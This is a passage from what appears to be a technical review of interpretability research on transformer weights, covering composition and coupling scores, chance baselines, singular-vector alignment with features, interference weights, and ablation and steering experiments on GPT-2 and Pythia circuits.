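Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), from the same university, extended the method to language models in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. They computed block Jacobians for more than 30 models on prompts from six standard benchmarks. The top directions of different blocks matched in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the match grew throughout training and became strongest between adjacent blocks. Lee found the same ordering by distance in small networks.

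Haas and colleagues showed that products of many random layers can align without training, but the untrained baseline rules out that explanation here. The alignment could still arise because training makes every block sensitive to the same few prominent directions of the residual stream, whether or not the blocks pass anything useful to one another.

Aubry and colleagues also report that models with higher average coupling score better on benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. Coupling predicted scores better than parameter count, depth or width did. Their coupling score is

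c = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

where A is the table described above, S is the diagonal matrix of one block's top K strengths, and the s's are those strengths. This score does not start at zero. Suppose two blocks share no directions, so that A is all zeros, and the K strengths are equal. The score is then 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10. For the benchmark comparison, K was a tenth of the model's width. In a model 4,096 wide, two completely unrelated blocks with equal strengths would score 0.95.

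Even when no directions match, the score therefore rises as strengths become more even, and its floor rises with width. This could explain some of the correlation with benchmark results. This problem doesn't affect the plots of the tables, which show a clear diagonal only after training.

Aubry and colleagues found an even closer relationship between coupling and accuracy in three small image transformers (R² = 0.93). But the data points were checkpoints from those three training runs. Both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

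A Jacobian measured on real prompts provides more evidence than the weights alone, because it shows that a small change along a direction would propagate on that prompt. It doesn't show that earlier blocks make such a change, and these experiments did not test whether altering the directions changes the model's answers.

### A chance level for every pair of heads

Unlike the two Jacobian studies, Wang examined which individual components connect, calculating the composition score for every eligible pair in seven language models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The components include attention heads, single neurons, and the matrices that carry tokens into and out of the model. Wang calls the score a coupling coefficient when it covers all of these, and the resulting graph a communication map. GPT-2 small has 633 million candidate pairs, and the largest model has 134 billion.

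Wang's baseline keeps each component's strengths and gives its directions a random orientation. A random direction in d dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction, because its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1. The squared score C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, so its average is also 1/d, whatever the strengths. Wang also gives the exact variance:

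Var(C²) = 2(Σpₖ² − 1/d)(Σqₗ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

As before, the p's and q's are the reader's and writer's shares of squared strength. The variance is largest when a few pieces hold most of the strength.

Each pair then has a z-score, the number of standard deviations between its C² and 1/d. The table shows the percentage of head pairs at least two standard deviations above and below chance.

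| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m, step 143,000 (end) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
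| Pythia-6.9B, trained | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In each trained model, 70–89% of head pairs had alignment far from chance, averaged over the three types of composition. In untrained models, 2–3% were far above chance and 2–3% far below, about what random orientations should give. High coupling appeared within the first thousand training steps. Most of the below-chance pairs, whose directions are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be, appeared later. V-composition had more pairs below chance than above it in every model, and Wang leaves the reason open.

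An alignment score can be statistically far from chance even when the alignment is weak. Wang gives enough detail to show this for one GPT-2 pair, head 7 in layer 4 (L4H7) and head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10). Its z-score is 15.7, while a pair with no coupling would have a z-score of −36, so C² is only about 44% above chance. The composition score is 0.043, compared with 0.036 at chance. Each score averages thousands of cosines, which makes chance variation so small that even a slight preference for shared directions gives a huge z-score.

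### Why random orientation is the wrong test for a single connection

Trained components can share directions without exchanging signals. In GPT-2 small, heads and neurons in every layer read the token embeddings' directions more than expected by chance. If Wang had selected every head pair whose alignment was at least two standard deviations above that of random orientations, the map would have included 47% of all candidate pairs.

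Wang therefore compared each head pair with others of the same composition type and layer distance, using the group's median score and a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the strongest pairs would have inflated their own baseline, and 61% of the selected connections would not have been selected. Wang then set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the selected connections should be false.

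This left 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates in GPT-2 small, or 3.7%. For the 5% error rate, a "false" connection is one that belongs with the ordinary pairs in its group, whether or not it affects what the model does. The method also assumes that genuine connections are rare. If half the pairs in a group were genuine, their scores would become part of the baseline, and most of them would not be selected.

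The choice of baseline affects how alignment appears to vary with the distance between layers. Wang found that 6% of head pairs one to five layers apart had a selected connection, compared with 11–14% of those seven or more layers apart. Aubry and colleagues found the strongest coupling between adjacent blocks. These results can both hold because each of Wang's groups has its own baseline, which removes any general tendency for nearby layers to match. Unusual pairs can be more common at long distances even if nearby pairs match better on average.

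### A different measure picks different pairs

The connections researchers find also depend on how they measure overlap. The projection kernel used by Yamagiwa and colleagues ignores singular values. In GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64 and averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, for random subspaces.

Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between this measure and the composition score was 0.84–0.89, depending on the type of composition. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, it fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop is a selection effect, because many pairs selected for a high score on one measure will have an ordinary score on the other, which lowers the correlation. Still, researchers would draw a circuit from these top pairs, and the two measures rank them very differently.

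Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel and the composition score with a circuit that other researchers had traced by experiment. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence about two people, such as "John gave a drink to", with the other person's name. For each type of composition, the projection kernel's 20 highest-scoring pairs included more of the heads with known roles than the composition score's did. The projection kernel also gave high scores to some links that the experiments had found, such as one from L8H10 to a head that copies the correct name into the answer. In a two-layer model, it separated two links between previous-token heads and an induction head from the remaining pairs, whereas the composition score was high for only one of them.

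This is a reason to prefer whole subspaces when looking for known circuits, but it doesn't show how often heads with no working connection also score highly. For V-composition, only one of the projection kernel's top 20 pairs joined two heads with known roles. The other 19 could be undiscovered connections or false matches, and the weights aren't enough to distinguish them.

### Connections between neurons

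Neuron pairs depart most clearly from chance. For two neurons, the composition score equals the alignment. Wang counted 140,927 pairs with an alignment of 0.2 or more among the 623 million eligible neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, where chance would produce about 14. The highest alignment was 0.89, compared with the 0.22 that would typically be the highest among 623 million random pairs.

The excess alignment is concentrated in a small number of pairs, so a smaller shared space does not explain these matches. If all neurons used only a fraction of the stream's dimensions, cosines would be more spread out across all pairs, but for most pairs the spread is within 3% of that for random directions in 768 dimensions.

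Wang also ran the model on ordinary text and measured the correlation between the activities of the two neurons in each pair. The median absolute correlation was 0.31 for the 2,066 pairs with an alignment of at least 0.5, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is some evidence that the connections carry signals, but it isn't conclusive, because two neurons can also be active together if both respond to the same earlier component.

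### What removing a group of heads tests

Wang used the 1,051 selected connections to sort the heads of GPT-2 small into densely connected groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, as identified by their behaviour. If the heads were shuffled among the groups, all five would land in the same group about once in 650 shuffles, so the connections contain information about what heads do.

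The next test measured copying. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and subtracted the loss on the second copy from the loss on the first. The difference, 12.4 nats per token in the intact model, measures how much having seen the sequence before lowers the loss. (Each extra nat of loss divides the probability the model gives the correct token by about 2.7.) Wang then fixed the outputs of chosen heads at their averages.

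| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying removed | Median for matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Whole group except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The random heads matched each set in number and layer. The third row is the most impressive because it excludes the heads already known to matter for copying. The group, identified from weights alone, also included other heads that copying depends on.

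But these ablations test heads, not the connections between them that the map describes. Fixing a head's output cuts all its connections, including those Wang did not select. To test one connection, a researcher would need to block the signal from one head to another while leaving both heads' other signals intact. A useful control would block the same number of unselected connections between the same heads.

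L4H11 is the highest-scoring head that writes to the keys of all five induction heads, so judging by the weights, it appears to be the main source of their input. Removing it cuts all five connections, but the table shows that copying falls by only 1.9%. Other heads may supply the same information or take over when L4H11 is missing, so the model does not necessarily need even the strongest connection in the map.

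Results from the other models are mixed:

| Model | Heads in the group | Copying removed | Random heads matched by layer | Random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

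A figure above 100% means the model did worse on the second copy than on the first. The original result replicates well in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing almost any 32 heads destroys copying, so the test is uninformative, as Wang acknowledges. The group in Pythia-2.8B contains 43% of the model's heads and more than half the heads in 17 layers. Half of the layer-matched control heads had to come from the group itself, which explains their large effect. The group is also too large to call a circuit in the usual sense.

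Wang came closer to testing the connections themselves by ablating the 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 small (2.7% of the total) that couple most strongly to the five induction heads. Copying fell by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% when matched random neurons were ablated. Ablating only the top 100 changed copying by less than 1%. Coupling to the induction heads therefore predicts which neurons matter for copying, but only across a large population. This test too removed everything each neuron writes, not only what the induction heads read.

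### Deleting the most coupled directions

In the last experiment, Wang removed directions from the residual stream instead of removing components. Wang scored each direction by summing its squared couplings with every attention matrix and with the model's input and output matrices, then took the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. From these, Wang chose the two whose coupling to position was strongest relative to their coupling to token identity, because an induction head has to find the token that came after an earlier match. Wang then deleted both directions from the stream before every layer and before the final output.

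This removed 82–96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. In GPT-2 small the effect was fairly selective, reducing copying by 92.3% and raising the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. Deleting the top two directions of the model's activity, a common alternative that requires running the model, removed 87.4% of copying but raised that loss by 7.0 nats.

In the three Pythia models, deleting Wang's two directions raised the text loss by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so these models had lost nearly all their ability to predict text. Their failure to copy is therefore weak evidence for a dedicated copying pathway. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of the positional signal reduced copying slightly more than deleting Wang's pair (87.9% against 85.9%) and did less damage to the prediction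 of ordinary text.

Wang also tried choosing the two directions in Pythia-160m by total coupling alone. Deleting them removed only 46% of copying, compared with 95.8% for the pair chosen with positional information. The Pythia models have no position-embedding matrix to inspect, so Wang estimated the positional signal by running them on random tokens. Wang used the weights to narrow the search to ten directions, but needed knowledge of the task and recordings from the running model to find the two that mattered most for copying.

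## Tests in models where the right answer is known

Wang found pairs of heads in GPT-2 small with unusually strong coupling, but had no list of the model's true connections to check them against. Researchers can do this check on a small model they build themselves, by choosing what it has to compute, training it, and comparing its weights with the right answer. Two results from this approach seem to conflict. In one, the singular directions of an attention head match the features the head needs. In the other, networks contain strong connections that do nothing useful.

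### An attention head with known features

In this literature, a feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents something in the input, such as a person's name. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each feature is present at random, with a random strength. The model makes a token vector by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results.

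Training has two goals. The first is to recover the 20 strengths from the token vector, which rewards keeping the features apart. The second is to make one attention head attend to a token when the query token contains one chosen feature and the key token contains another. Training can change both the features and the head's weights.

Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. With the head, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose query-side and key-side directions matched the chosen query and key features. In a larger version with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 relevant features matched singular directions. Pairs that required more attention had larger singular values.

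Singular directions are at right angles to each other, so 20 features can match 20 of them only if the features are at right angles too. In the toy model, the features reach this arrangement during training. In a run with four pairs, the singular direction for the most important query feature settled around step 1,500. The next one kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted as well. Alignment therefore arises partly because the features move to match the head's singular directions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and features that match one head's singular directions may not match those of the others. Franco and colleagues leave open how the features would be divided among many heads.

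The result held across different numbers of features, head sizes, balances between the two goals and random seeds. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs then occurred together too rarely for the head to learn them.

### Whitened features

Franco and colleagues also prove what the head should learn when the features are fixed and only one pair matters. Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in the query token and the columns of Y those that can appear in the key token. If the head must detect x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key, the best QK matrix is

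W_QK = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where Σ_X = XXᵀ, Σ_Y = YYᵀ and α is a positive constant. This matrix has one piece. Its query-side direction is not x₁ itself but Σ_X⁻¹x₁, which is x₁ after whitening. Whitening turns a direction away from whatever the features have in common.

Suppose a head must respond to the query feature (1, 0) but not to a second one, (0.6, 0.8). Whitening (1, 0) gives (1, −0.75), which lies along the unit vector (0.8, −0.6). This direction is at right angles to the second feature, so the head responds only to the first, but its alignment with the first is only 0.8. If the second feature were (0.96, 0.28), which is much closer to the first, the alignment would drop to 0.28 and the head would still separate the two perfectly. Separating similar features can therefore require a low alignment.

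The singular directions are guaranteed to equal the features only when Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix, meaning that the features are spread evenly in all directions.

The proof partly assumes the whitening. In the theorem, a head learns to imitate a teacher head that Franco and colleagues define by the whitened formula. They prove that the whitened QK matrix imitates this teacher better than any other. The formula is a reasonable choice because it is the least-squares solution for giving the pair x₁ and y₁ a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. The theorem doesn't show that a real head has such a teacher.

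### How uneven the features can be

A second theorem limits how far the singular directions can deviate when the features are slightly uneven. Unevenness here is the largest singular value of E, where Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E) for N features in D dimensions. If both sides are equally uneven, the bound is informative only when this value is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated it for each layer of GPT-2 small, using features found by a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activity as a sum of many candidate features. Their estimates were between 10 and 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2 small.

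They therefore tested uneven features directly. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them all along one random direction and trained only the head to detect four pairs. Even when the unevenness was near the top of the range measured in GPT-2, the mean cosine between the needed features and their best-matching singular directions was above 0.75.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds because each feature is compared with ten singular directions and only the best match counts. Ten random directions at right angles to one another in a 10-dimensional space would give an average best match of about 0.61. The stretching also tilts the features towards one another. At an unevenness of 50, a typical feature has a cosine of 0.92 with the stretched direction, so one singular vector near that direction could match several features. The test would be stronger if each feature had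 to match a different singular direction.

### A test for language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment instead. A head's attention score for stream vectors x and y splits into one term per piece of its QK matrix:

xᵀW_QK y = σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

If each singular direction matches one feature, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few terms should account for most of the attention score. This is called sparse attention decomposition. The score being decomposed is the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

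Researchers ran Pythia-160M on one indirect object identification prompt and examined 12 head-and-token pairs from a circuit that other researchers had already traced. Early in training, the score was spread over many pieces. By the end of training, one to four pieces were typically enough to reach the score. In GPT-2 small, most of the heads they examined also needed only a few pieces on average across 128 prompts.

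Randomly rotating the singular directions in Pythia while keeping the singular values made the sparsity disappear. The sparsity therefore depends on where the directions point, and isn't just the result of a few very large singular values. This is good evidence that training fits a head's singular directions to signals that the head receives.

It's weaker evidence that each direction represents one concept. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may match directions shared by many features. Their count of pieces can also be too low because other terms can be negative. The count stops once the largest terms together reach or exceed the full score. If the terms are 6, 5, −4 and −3, the full score is 4. The first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one, although all four terms are large.

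In several of the Pythia heads, the largest contributions came from pieces with some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because a piece's contribution also depends on how large the two tokens' components are along its directions. A piece with singular value 1 contributes 100 if both components are 10, while a piece with singular value 10 contributes 10 if both are 1. Whitening may be part of the reason. It divides by the spread of the features, so a head can read along directions where features are large and common with a smaller singular value.

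This is a problem for the composition score, which weights each piece by its squared strength and so gives the least weight to the pieces that matter most in these heads. Comparing single pieces, as Merullo and colleagues did, avoids the weighting, but the individual directions are unstable if the smallest strengths are nearly equal.

### From one head to two layers

All of these results concern what a single head reads. A claim about a pathway between layers must also identify the component that wrote the signal, because the earlier head whose output direction matches best may have contributed nothing to the feature that the later head reads. Circuit tracing with singular vectors can identify that component. For example, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) splits the head's input into the outputs of the earlier components.

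Whitening complicates ranking components by alignment. In the example above, the head reads along (0.8, −0.6) to detect the feature (1, 0). An earlier component that writes exactly this feature has an alignment of 0.8 with the head. Another component that writes along (0.8, −0.6) has an alignment of 1, so it would rank higher, even though its output is a mixture of 1.25 times the first feature and −0.75 times the second.

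### Why crowding creates interference weights

The second line of work starts from superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. These features cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a layer that reads one also picks up some of the others. The resulting connections are called interference weights.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in a model that compresses its inputs and then tries to restore them:

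output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W compresses the features into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands them again, and b is a bias. The right answer is known because each feature should affect only its own output. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, so the diagonal entries are real connections and the rest are interference.

Under some conditions, such a model arranges five features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. If the feature vectors have length 1, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. None of these cross-connections is needed for the task. A bias of about −0.31 stops a single active feature from activating its neighbours' outputs, so the model can work despite cross-connections that would look meaningful on a wiring diagram.

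Larger models have the same problem. If 100 features of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the virtual weights between different features must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20, no matter how training arranges the features.

This toy model is also a counterexample to the simplest form of the alignment claim. The second matrix is the transpose of the first, so the two layers are exactly balanced and their singular directions match perfectly. Yet 20 of the 25 virtual weights in the pentagon are interference, and the aligned directions carry these along with the five real connections.

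Olah and colleagues tried a harder version, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the target is a sparse random circuit instead of a copy of the input. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so researchers couldn't separate them by ignoring small weights. Comparing two training runs was more helpful. In the simpler model, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a fully trained version, the interference weights had more structure but still didn't agree between runs.

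### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers then looked for interference in a model trained on ordinary text and code. This is the one-layer model with the misleading weight from "IN" to "utions". It has 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. To make its feed-forward block easier to interpret, the researchers replaced the block with 4,096 learned features plus a correction for the remaining error. They multiplied out the direct connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

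They score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight w from a token to a possible next token j, the effectiveness is

½w² × average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is 1 when the first token is present and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to j.

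The formula explains how a large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose a weight of 4 raises the score of a token with a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 1 raises the score of a token with a probability of one half. If their source tokens are equally common, the smaller weight is about 16,000 times more effective, because other parts of the model have already made the larger weight's token very unlikely.

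This happens to the weight from "IN" to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. To finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down and "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is more likely to follow "IN" in general.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its effect. The largest weights of the Chinese-text feature are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the order. But for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights point to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

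A large weight can also have little net effect because another path cancels it. One feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights come from token positions. The same positions reach the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. The two paths add up to a roughly constant input, so position explains little about when the feature is active. Someone who looked only at the direct weights would think that the feature tracks position.

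### How much of the network is interference

The researchers removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level. Most of the possible direct connections in this model therefore do little, and measuring their effect on real text is a much better way to tell which ones matter than measuring their size.

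In a random sample of 7,765 weights, however, 48% had positive average helpfulness, and the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Keeping about 2.4% of all the weights would preserve 90% of the benefit. But 2.4% of 331 million is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, so the wiring diagram is too large to read even after interference is removed.

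The model was small and was trained on only about 98 million tokens, each used once. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might remove some of the interference. Its virtual weights also connect tokens and features instead of singular directions. But a matching pair of singular directions passes on part of every feature that overlaps it, so one pathway can combine helpful and harmful connections.

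### Directions that real inputs don't use

An attention head can also have strong singular directions that do little on real inputs. If every key token has the same component along a direction, that direction has no effect on attention, however large its singular value.

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, scored each piece of a head's QK matrix by

importance = σ × √(query variance × key variance)

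where the variances measure how much real tokens differ along the piece's two directions. They then removed the least important pieces from seven trained models without retraining them. In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model that finds answers in a passage, they kept an average of 29 of the 64 pieces per head. The model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 83.01 to 82.85.

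Singular values alone were a poor guide to which pieces to keep. On another question-answering dataset, the researchers removed pieces from layers 4 to 7 of the same model. The F1 score was 59.8 when they used their importance score and 20.7 when they ranked pieces only by singular value, although ranking by singular value kept about ten more pieces per head.

Pieces can't be removed safely from every layer. Removing the same share of total importance from the middle layers of MiniLM, a smaller question-answering model, lowered F1 by 50 points. The importance score can also miss pieces that affect attention. If all queries have the same component along a direction but the keys differ, the query variance is zero and so is the score, but the piece can draw more attention to some tokens than others. For example, with a strength of 1, a constant query component of 5 and key components of 0 and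 1, the piece gives the second token an advantage of 5.

Wonsuk Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, compared the QK weights with the attention scores they produce in five language models. In a typical GPT-2 head, 49 of the QK matrix's 64 components are needed to account for 90% of its squared size. But on a passage of 256 tokens, two components explain 90% of the variation in the head's attention scores. Across the five models, reaching 90% took 2 to 11 components for the scores and 38 to 75 for the weights.

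The remaining directions can still be useful. The components that dominate the scores change with the text, so a direction that is inactive in one passage may be active in another. Small components can also matter because the softmax can magnify small differences. When Lee kept only the top ten components, 16–23% of a token's attention typically moved to other positions.

If real tokens hardly vary along the direction an earlier component writes to, the model barely uses the connection this makes possible with a later head, even when the two match perfectly. We can't detect this from the weights alone, because the variation depends on the data.

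### Separate directions for the connections that matter most

The two lines of work differ mainly in how many features their models must handle relative to the dimensions available. Franco and colleagues found the cleanest alignment when the head had at least as many dimensions as feature pairs to detect. They also tried the same model with a five-dimensional head and up to ten pairs. The most important pairs kept singular directions of their own, but the least important ones all shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could no longer tell these pairs apart, so it could respond to a query feature from one pair and a key feature from another, which is a form of interference.

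*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in another single-head model. The head had to find the token that matched a query on two hidden variables, each with several independent parts. Each part of the query interacted mainly with the same part of the key when the head had enough dimensions for all the parts, but different parts also interacted when it had too few.

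To find the directions that carry each variable, the researchers compared queries and keys that match on that variable with those that don't, and took an SVD of the difference. Swapping two tokens' key components along the directions for both variables moved all the attention from one token to the other. Swapping components along the same number of random directions moved much less. The directions therefore affect which token gets attention, but finding them required inputs designed around variables the researchers already knew.

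The Anthropic model fits the same explanation. Its most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Training exerts much more pressure to correct a connection that often changes the output than one that rarely does. Important connections can therefore be free of interference even when a much larger number of minor ones interfere with each other.

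Many of a head's strong connections can be useless even if the features it needs tend to match its singular directions. Someone searching a trained network for circuits needs to know how often an aligned direction is needed, rather than how often a needed feature is aligned. The simplest toy head can't provide the first rate because it performed one task and had only one large singular value, which left no strong unused directions to mistake for features. Real heads spread their strength over dozens of directions. A toy model with two attention layers and a known set of links between them would be a better test, because researchers could count how many of its aligned pairs fall outside that set.

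## What happens when aligned directions are removed or changed

A real language model has no known set of links to check aligned directions against, but researchers can test the directions by intervening on them. Merullo and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

### Single pieces of the inhibition heads

One of the prompts is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Mover heads copy a name from the prompt into the answer. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice, and inhibition heads then reduce the mover heads' attention to "John" so that they copy "Mary". Merullo and colleagues studied one duplicate-token head (L3H0), four inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) and one mover head (L9H9). The inhibition heads act on the mover head's queries, and the duplicate-token head changes what the inhibition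 heads copy.

These pairs had not stood out in whole-head composition scores, but in each inhibition head one piece matched L9H9's QK matrix far better than the rest, and in L3H0 two pieces did. The matching pieces were not the strongest ones (the piece in L7H9 ranks seventh of 64 by singular value, and the one in L8H6 ranks third), which helps explain why the pairs did not stand out in the whole-head scores.

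To test a piece, they set its singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's value and output matrices, and ran the model on IOI prompts. They measured an inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. A score of 1 means all the attention goes to the correct name, and 0 means the two names get equal attention. The intact model averages about 0.7. Removing the best-aligned piece of one head generally lowered the score by 7–14%.

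That is the effect of removing only one of the 64 pieces in one of four heads at a time. A reverse test kept one piece in each inhibition head and removed the other 63. The score was 0.3 with the best-aligned pieces and 0.04 with the strongest. Alignment was therefore a much better guide than strength to which pieces mattered, although the aligned pieces alone gave less than half the normal score. The researchers chose pieces that both matched L9H9 and affected the inhibition score, so the selection didn't depend only on the weights.

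### Switching the name the model avoids

Removing a signal shows that something depends on it, but not what the signal means. Merullo and colleagues therefore replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of one piece's output direction. They did this on 200 prompts, with the repeated name first in half and second in the other half.

For L8H10, moving the multiplier one way made the mover head L9H9 attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way did the same for the second, whichever name the prompt repeated. The inserted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so the direction must encode which position to attend to less, not which word. Random heads and other pieces did not have this effect. Adding multiples of the output directions of L3H0's two matching pieces to the residual stream at one of the names gave similar control.

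This is strong evidence for a functional connection, because a reversal that depends on position and works in both directions is much less likely to happen by accident than a drop in performance.

The same directions also matter in a second task, called Laundry List. The prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model must supply the missing one. The researchers set the matching pieces of three inhibition heads to values that pointed L9H9 towards the correct object's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. With around ten objects, the regions that select different positions became small and fragmented, and the intervention helped less. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the values, so the experiment shows what the directions can control,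 not how to improve the model at the task.

A similar link appears in Pythia-160m, where one inhibition head acts on a mover head mainly through a single piece. Adding the fully trained version of this piece to earlier checkpoints strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition.

### Where alignment and function come apart

Removing the best-aligned piece of L7H3 had little effect on its own, even though earlier circuit work identified L7H3 as an inhibition head. The result is ambiguous because the other three heads may supply enough of the same signal to compensate.

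L8H3 is a clearer case where ranking candidates by alignment gives the wrong answer for IOI. Merullo and colleagues searched every head before layer 9 for pieces that match L9H9's QK matrix. The best match was the strongest piece of L8H3, a head that nobody had placed in the IOI circuit, and removing that piece changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

The piece may do something else. L8H3 attends to nouns that suit the current verb. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gives "book" about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% when the verb doesn't fit the noun. The researchers guessed that it points the mover head towards relevant words. When they added a large multiple of the piece's output direction to the stream on ordinary text, L9H9's average attention to the word L8H3 had selected rose from 9% to 12%, but the result varied across examples. They call this suggestive,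 and it is weak evidence that the model normally uses the connection, because a large push moved attention by only three percentage points.

Alignment can also miss a real pathway. The previous-token head L4H11 has a well-established link to the keys of the induction head L5H5, but no single component of L4H11 stood out in its match with L5H5. This is likely because an induction head needs a signal that identifies which of many thousands of tokens came before, and such a signal takes many directions. Inhibition only requires choosing between two positions, so one direction is enough. L4H11 did stand out in Wang's whole-head scores.

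Alignment is not sufficient for a functional pathway on a given task, as L8H3 shows. The induction heads show that a pathway can also function without one outstanding pair of aligned directions. A direct pathway needs some overlap between what one component writes and what the other reads, but that overlap can be spread thinly over many pairs.

The successes also come from a favourable sample. The researchers included the four inhibition heads because earlier experiments had shown that they matter. The search for new connections started from the weights instead, and its best candidate failed on the one task where the researchers knew what to look for.

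### Tracing signals that the model actually sends

Merullo and colleagues' edits remove a piece from a head altogether, so L9H9 and every other later component lose its signal. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, came closer to testing individual connections. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts and looked at cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token. They split each attention score into its 64 terms and kept only as many of the largest positive terms as needed for the rest to sum to zero or less. They usually kept 20 or fewer, and often only two or three.

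They then measured how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions. They kept the smallest group of heads that supplied 70% of the total, then traced back from those heads in the same way. The most frequent connections joined 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known circuit heads that the trace could have reached.

To test a connection, they subtracted its signal (ablation) or added a second copy of it (boosting). A global intervention changed the earlier head's output, which can affect everything downstream, while a local one changed only the input to the later head. For almost every connection they tested, ablation made the model worse at IOI and boosting made it better. The changes to the stream vectors were tiny. After a local intervention, the cosine between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999.

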